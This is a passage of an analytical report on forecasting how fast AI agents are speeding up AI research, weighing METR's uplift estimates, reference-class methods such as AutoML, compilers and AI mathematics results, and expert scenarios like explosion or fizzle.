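Kwa's estimate implies that progress is about 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR thought plausible. The two estimates need not conflict, because Kwa's is for the spring and METR's last data are from October, when Anthropic had stronger models. But the code provides no independent evidence that the speed of progress has doubled. The self-reported 12-fold uplift is consistent with a doubling, mainly because large errors in uplift have little effect on the estimate of overall progress. If the true uplift were 8-fold, overall progress would still be 1.9 times as fast.

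### Faster progress without independent agents

METR's finding is compatible with the result of InnovationEval, in which agents failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. InnovationEval tested agents working alone, while at Anthropic people and agents work together. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

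One researcher METR interviewed described how the speedup can happen anyway. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI doing that work, they tried far more ideas.

Suppose a team can think of ten ideas a week but has time to test only two, and one tested idea in 50 improves the model. The team finds about two improvements a year. If agents let it test six ideas a week, it finds about six, even though the agents contribute no ideas. The gain stops at ten tests a week unless people or agents come up with more ideas. It stops earlier if the extra ideas are worse or the team runs out of compute.

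Like agents, Zoph and Le's system ran experiments faster than people could, but it could only choose from a list of options, while an agent can implement most ideas a researcher can describe. Agents can therefore speed up the field even if, like AutoML, they fail to come up with the important ideas.

### How far the evidence reaches

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that using agents makes AI improve faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite the hidden data and the wide range of estimates. The finding surprised even close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

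The evidence supports that claim for one company and for tasks whose results are easy to grade. A model can get better at such tasks twice as fast without improving that quickly at open-ended research, where somebody has to decide what is worth trying. Even for the graded tasks, the evidence for a speedup is stronger than the evidence for how much of it AI caused. A forecaster who accepts METR's numbers but gives some weight to Tadepalli's or nostalgebraist's explanation should estimate AI's contribution as a factor below 1.7, though probably above 1.

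METR did not find that agents can do all of the research, but some forecasters expect that soon. Lifland and colleagues now all think that an AI system will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They moved their dates earlier because AI's contribution seemed larger than they had thought. That is reasonable, but the new dates depend on the 80% estimate, whose basis is redacted.

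The evidence that speedups will compound is weaker still. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable models must add research labor, that labor must increase total research effort despite limited compute, and that effort must make models more capable. He thinks the assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first step, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if many gains appear only at scale.

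Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted. The public data are consistent with a single steepening of the trend in late 2025, whereas compounding would make the trend keep getting steeper. Cotra's argument gives some reason to expect continued steepening, since even holding the doubled pace would require increasing help from AI. If Anthropic's progress from October 2026 to October 2027 is much faster than in the year before, without a matching rise in compute, that will be better evidence of compounding than the first doubling was.

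## Choosing a reference class

METR's assessment covers one company and about a year of faster progress, so forecasters also turn to reference-class forecasting. They pick a group of similar past efforts, find out how often those efforts succeeded, and use that rate as a starting point.

The method grew out of research on why plans go wrong. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of earlier ones. They called this the inside view and blamed it for overly optimistic forecasts. A planner who takes the outside view sets aside the details of the plan and asks how comparable projects went.

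In McKinsey Quarterly, Daniel Kahneman described working on a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the idea into a practical way to check forecasts of costs and demand. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, describes one such check on a proposed rail line, the A-Train. Based on benchmark cases, a ridership shortfall of 15% or more was 16 times as likely as the official forecast implied, and the investor who had asked for the check declined to fund the line. The planners had also cited similar projects, but they used only the forecasts for those projects and couldn't show that the forecasts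 had been accurate.

Rail lines resemble each other fairly closely, but any case belongs to many classes, and its probability of success depends on which one the forecaster uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have usually seen it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the other main interpretations also have it, including those that treat probability as a personal degree of belief.

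A research agent is an optimizer, a programming tool, a possible replacement for an expert profession and a language model, and each class has a different track record.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, urged forecasters to use the outside view far more. He changed his mind in *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, because people had begun to use the term for many different things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, but that the others benefited from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting.

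Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes, but he wants people to name the method they are using. He distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, the argument from AutoML is an analogy. He also thinks it is backwards to say that forecasters have to rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI take off. In his view, the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to look at.

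Other forecasters replied that most of the methods on his list are forms of statistical reasoning, which research on good forecasting supports, and that people still use too little of it. Both sides still have to choose the cases. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that somebody has to define what counts as similar. If that choice is subjective, the outside view depends on an inside view. Anyone who puts agents in the same class as AutoML has already made a judgment about how both work.

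### Narrow optimizers and programming tools

AutoML belongs to a class of programs that optimize a narrow, well-defined problem. Its payoff was modest, but other programs in the class did better. For example, chip designers use software to place and connect billions of transistors, and nobody could design a modern processor by hand. Whether the class as a whole looks disappointing depends on how many tools like chip-design software a forecaster includes.

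Compilers belong to a different class. They translate code people can read into the machine code a computer runs. According to Toner and colleagues, some observers consider using AI within human-driven research about as mundane as the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Compilers made programmers much more productive, and people stayed in charge. Programmers also use existing compilers to build better ones, but this feedback loop did not lead to an explosion.

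There is no agreed figure for how much compilers sped up computing research, so a forecaster can't get a success rate from them. Compilers may also resemble language models only superficially, because a compiler translates what somebody has already specified, however good it becomes, while language models keep taking on new tasks.

### Loud announcements and cautious forecasts

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, counts this one as a miss. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, four were misses. The other three missed predictions were that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, become smarter than any human,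 and join the workforce as agents. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Five cases are a small sample, the site features the loudest predictions, and only Hinton's is about replacing an expert profession. A miss also means only that the predicted event did not happen by the stated date. AI did not write 90% of code by 2025, but by May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Concluding from the miss that AI would not write most of a leading company's code would have been wrong within months.

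Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different set of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. These are some of his examples:

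| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

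Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above average but still far too low. He explains that he had bet on something halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He also says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. People who doubt that good benchmark scores will lead to good research assume a similar gap.

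The two sets of grades are compatible because they cover different forecasters. Todd also found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. If the same correction worked over longer periods, which is untested, Clark's date of the end of 2028 would become a range from the end of 2028 to early 2034.

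Todd's examples come from the same 18 months and largely reflect one trend, so they are closer to one big surprise than to many separate ones. Most measure what models can do or how much revenue they generate. Todd notes that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. Faster AI research is an effect of using models, so a forecaster could reasonably compare it with either capabilities and revenue or employment and output.

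### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the field in which AI has most clearly done research that experts wanted done. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Todd, when more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024 about when AI would solve a problem of this kind, their median answer was about 2054.

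Skeptics can reply that mathematics is special because proofs can be checked exactly. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Exact checking matters most when success is rare. Suppose a system attempts 4,000 problems and solves 370. A reviewer who accepts 10% of the failed attempts would let through 363 false results, so almost half of the accepted results would be wrong. A Lean checker would let through almost none, provided the problem is stated correctly. Automated reviewers of AI research papers are far less reliable than a Lean checker.

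Those numbers are close to a real case. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so most results did not depend on one. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

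Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. djbinder found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A single counterexample disproves a general claim and is often simple to verify, so one would expect most of AI's results to be counterexamples if easy checking were the main reason for its success.

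Proof checkers existed for decades before this wave of results, so the change in 2026 was in the models. AutoML also had an automatic score and still achieved little, although that score, unlike a valid proof, was noisy and only a proxy for what researchers wanted.

Developers can also train models on exact answers. Even a proof written in ordinary language can be checked by careful reading alone, while testing a new training method requires GPUs. Leech and colleagues say an average result in the release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Each agent in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had 3,000 GPU-hours.

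Exact checking therefore probably explains much of why this happened first in mathematics and why there were so many results. It doesn't explain where the ideas came from. For AI research, the results in mathematics are good evidence that language models can find ideas experts missed, but weak evidence about how fast they can find them when every test is slow and noisy.

Even within mathematics, the success rate depends on which problems are counted. It is 32% for djbinder's top 100 and about 9% for the problems OpenAI tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of Paul Erdős's questions that were still open in August 2026, required a Lean proof, and allowed each AI $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. djbinder counted successes by anyone using any system at any cost, while Adamczewski and Bloom tested individual models on a fixed budget, using problems that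 earlier AI systems had failed to solve.

### How the weights drive the answer

A forecaster who can't settle on one class can combine several. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends this approach, with a final adjustment for anything the classes leave out. If class *i* has success rate $r_i$ and the forecaster gives it a similarity score $s_i$, the combined probability is

$$p=\frac{\sum_i s_i r_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

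Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of narrow optimizers transformed their field and that language models succeeded at 70% of the tasks people had thought were years away. The forecast for research agents is then:

| How similar agents seem | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Three times as similar to narrow optimizers | 25% |
| Equally similar to both | 40% |
| Three times as similar to earlier language models | 55% |

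The forecast more than doubles from the top row to the bottom because the similarity scores change, while both success rates stay the same. Those scores come from the forecaster's judgment. Better data on the success rates would change the forecast much less. If the forecaster weights the classes equally and corrects the 70% success rate to 60%, the forecast falls by only five percentage points.

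Splitting a class also changes the result. Adding mathematics as a third class, also with a 70% success rate and the same weight as the others, would raise the middle forecast from 40% to 50%. But the recent results in mathematics came from language models doing something people had thought was years away, so this would count much of the same evidence twice. Skeptics can make the same mistake by listing architecture search and hyperparameter optimization as separate disappointments.

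A deeper flaw in the example is that it counts optimizers as successful if they transform a field, but language models as successful if they do a task. The record of language models is therefore most useful for predicting which research tasks agents will be able to do. AutoML and compilers are closer precedents for how a working tool affects a field's overall pace. None of the classes includes a clear case of a technology that did all of the research needed to improve itself.

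### What makes a class informative

In a useful reference class, whatever made the earlier efforts succeed or fail also affects the new case. The class has enough cases, and the new case resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other. Ideally, the forecaster also chooses the class before knowing the outcomes, because afterwards it is always possible to find a failure or success that supports a preferred forecast.

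AutoML only partly meets the requirement of a shared cause. Like AutoML, agents depend on goals that people set and on small experiments, but they are largely free of AutoML's short lists of options and can attempt the whole research job. The relevance of AutoML's record depends on whether it had one main obstacle or several. If the main obstacle was that it automated too little of the job, its record is almost irrelevant to agents. If it had four obstacles, each enough to keep the payoff small, agents would have to overcome all four.

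The history of machine learning suggests that only some of AutoML's limitations kept it from automating research. Human researchers made progress despite small experiments and weak baselines, so the more likely obstacles are AutoML's narrow search spaces, the small share of a researcher's job it covered and, less certainly, its dependence on humans to set its goals.

AutoML also provides very few cases. A simple formula known as Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success from *k* successes in *n* cases as

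$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

for someone with no other information. If AutoML is a single failure, the estimate is 1/3, while ten independent failures would bring it down to 1/12. One disappointing episode leaves plenty of room for success.

Counting each of the more than 1,000 papers on architecture search as a separate case would not help much, because they shared methods, benchmarks and search spaces. If the outcomes of *n* cases all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about as much as

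$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 1,000 papers and a correlation of 0.5, that is two. Todd's forecasts have the same weakness, and so do the mathematical results, many of which came from a few closely related models.

Almost everyone who cites AutoML as a precedent chose it after learning how it turned out. Skeptics cite it because it disappointed, and optimists now cite mathematics because AI has succeeded there. The table gives a rough judgment of all five reference classes.

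| Class | Shared cause | Independent cases | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML and other narrow optimizers | Partial | Few | No |
| Programming tools | Weak | Many, but with unmeasured outcomes | No |
| Announcements about professions | Weak | One among the five graded | Yes, but the site selects loud ones |
| Language models on tasks thought years away | Strong for tasks, weaker for overall pace | Few, because one trend drives most of them | Yes |
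| Mathematics | Strong for finding ideas, weak for testing them | Few, despite hundreds of problems | Only in *FrontierMath Erdős* |

The record of language models is the best reference class, mainly because agents are language models and the forecasters recorded their numerical forecasts in advance. But it is a better guide to which tasks agents will master than to how much faster AI will improve as a result.

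### What experts expect

Another option is to rely on people who know the field. The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed had different ideas of how research works, which helps explain why their guesses of the speedup from full automation ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. One said that experiments already had to wait for compute, so extra labor would not help enormously. Another expected a discovery on the scale of the transformer within three to ten years, and thought that abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it. They also disagreed about whether researchers could choose experiments much better. One thought many people already chose well and that noise in the results limited further improvement, while another thought a few experiments produced most of the value, so better choices could help greatly.

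The interviewers thought the five best represented researchers who expect fairly quick progress. All five were also describing what would happen after full automation, so even the guess of 20 is not evidence that full automation is near.

Participants in the July 2025 workshop had similar disagreements. Toner and colleagues describe four patterns that they might have had in mind:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of research, and the speedup rises from 20% to 10-fold, 100-fold and beyond.
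- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of research, but each round of work produces too little improvement to keep the process going.
- **Amdahl's law:** some activities stay hard to automate and limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

In their early stages, all four would look much the same from outside, with agents doing more of the work and research going somewhat faster. Seeing these changes therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind about which of the four is happening.

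Toner and colleagues also found that both camps can explain away results that seem to count against them. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When agents take over more research tasks, the fast camp sees momentum, but the slow camp can answer that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, and that agents will soon run out of them.

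Some observations would still help distinguish the patterns. The workshop report suggests tracking how much compute companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI, and whether researchers whose tasks have been automated keep finding new work that AI can't do. A steady supply of such work would be evidence for the expanding pie. But Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting the direction of research, may not appear until shortly before full automation.
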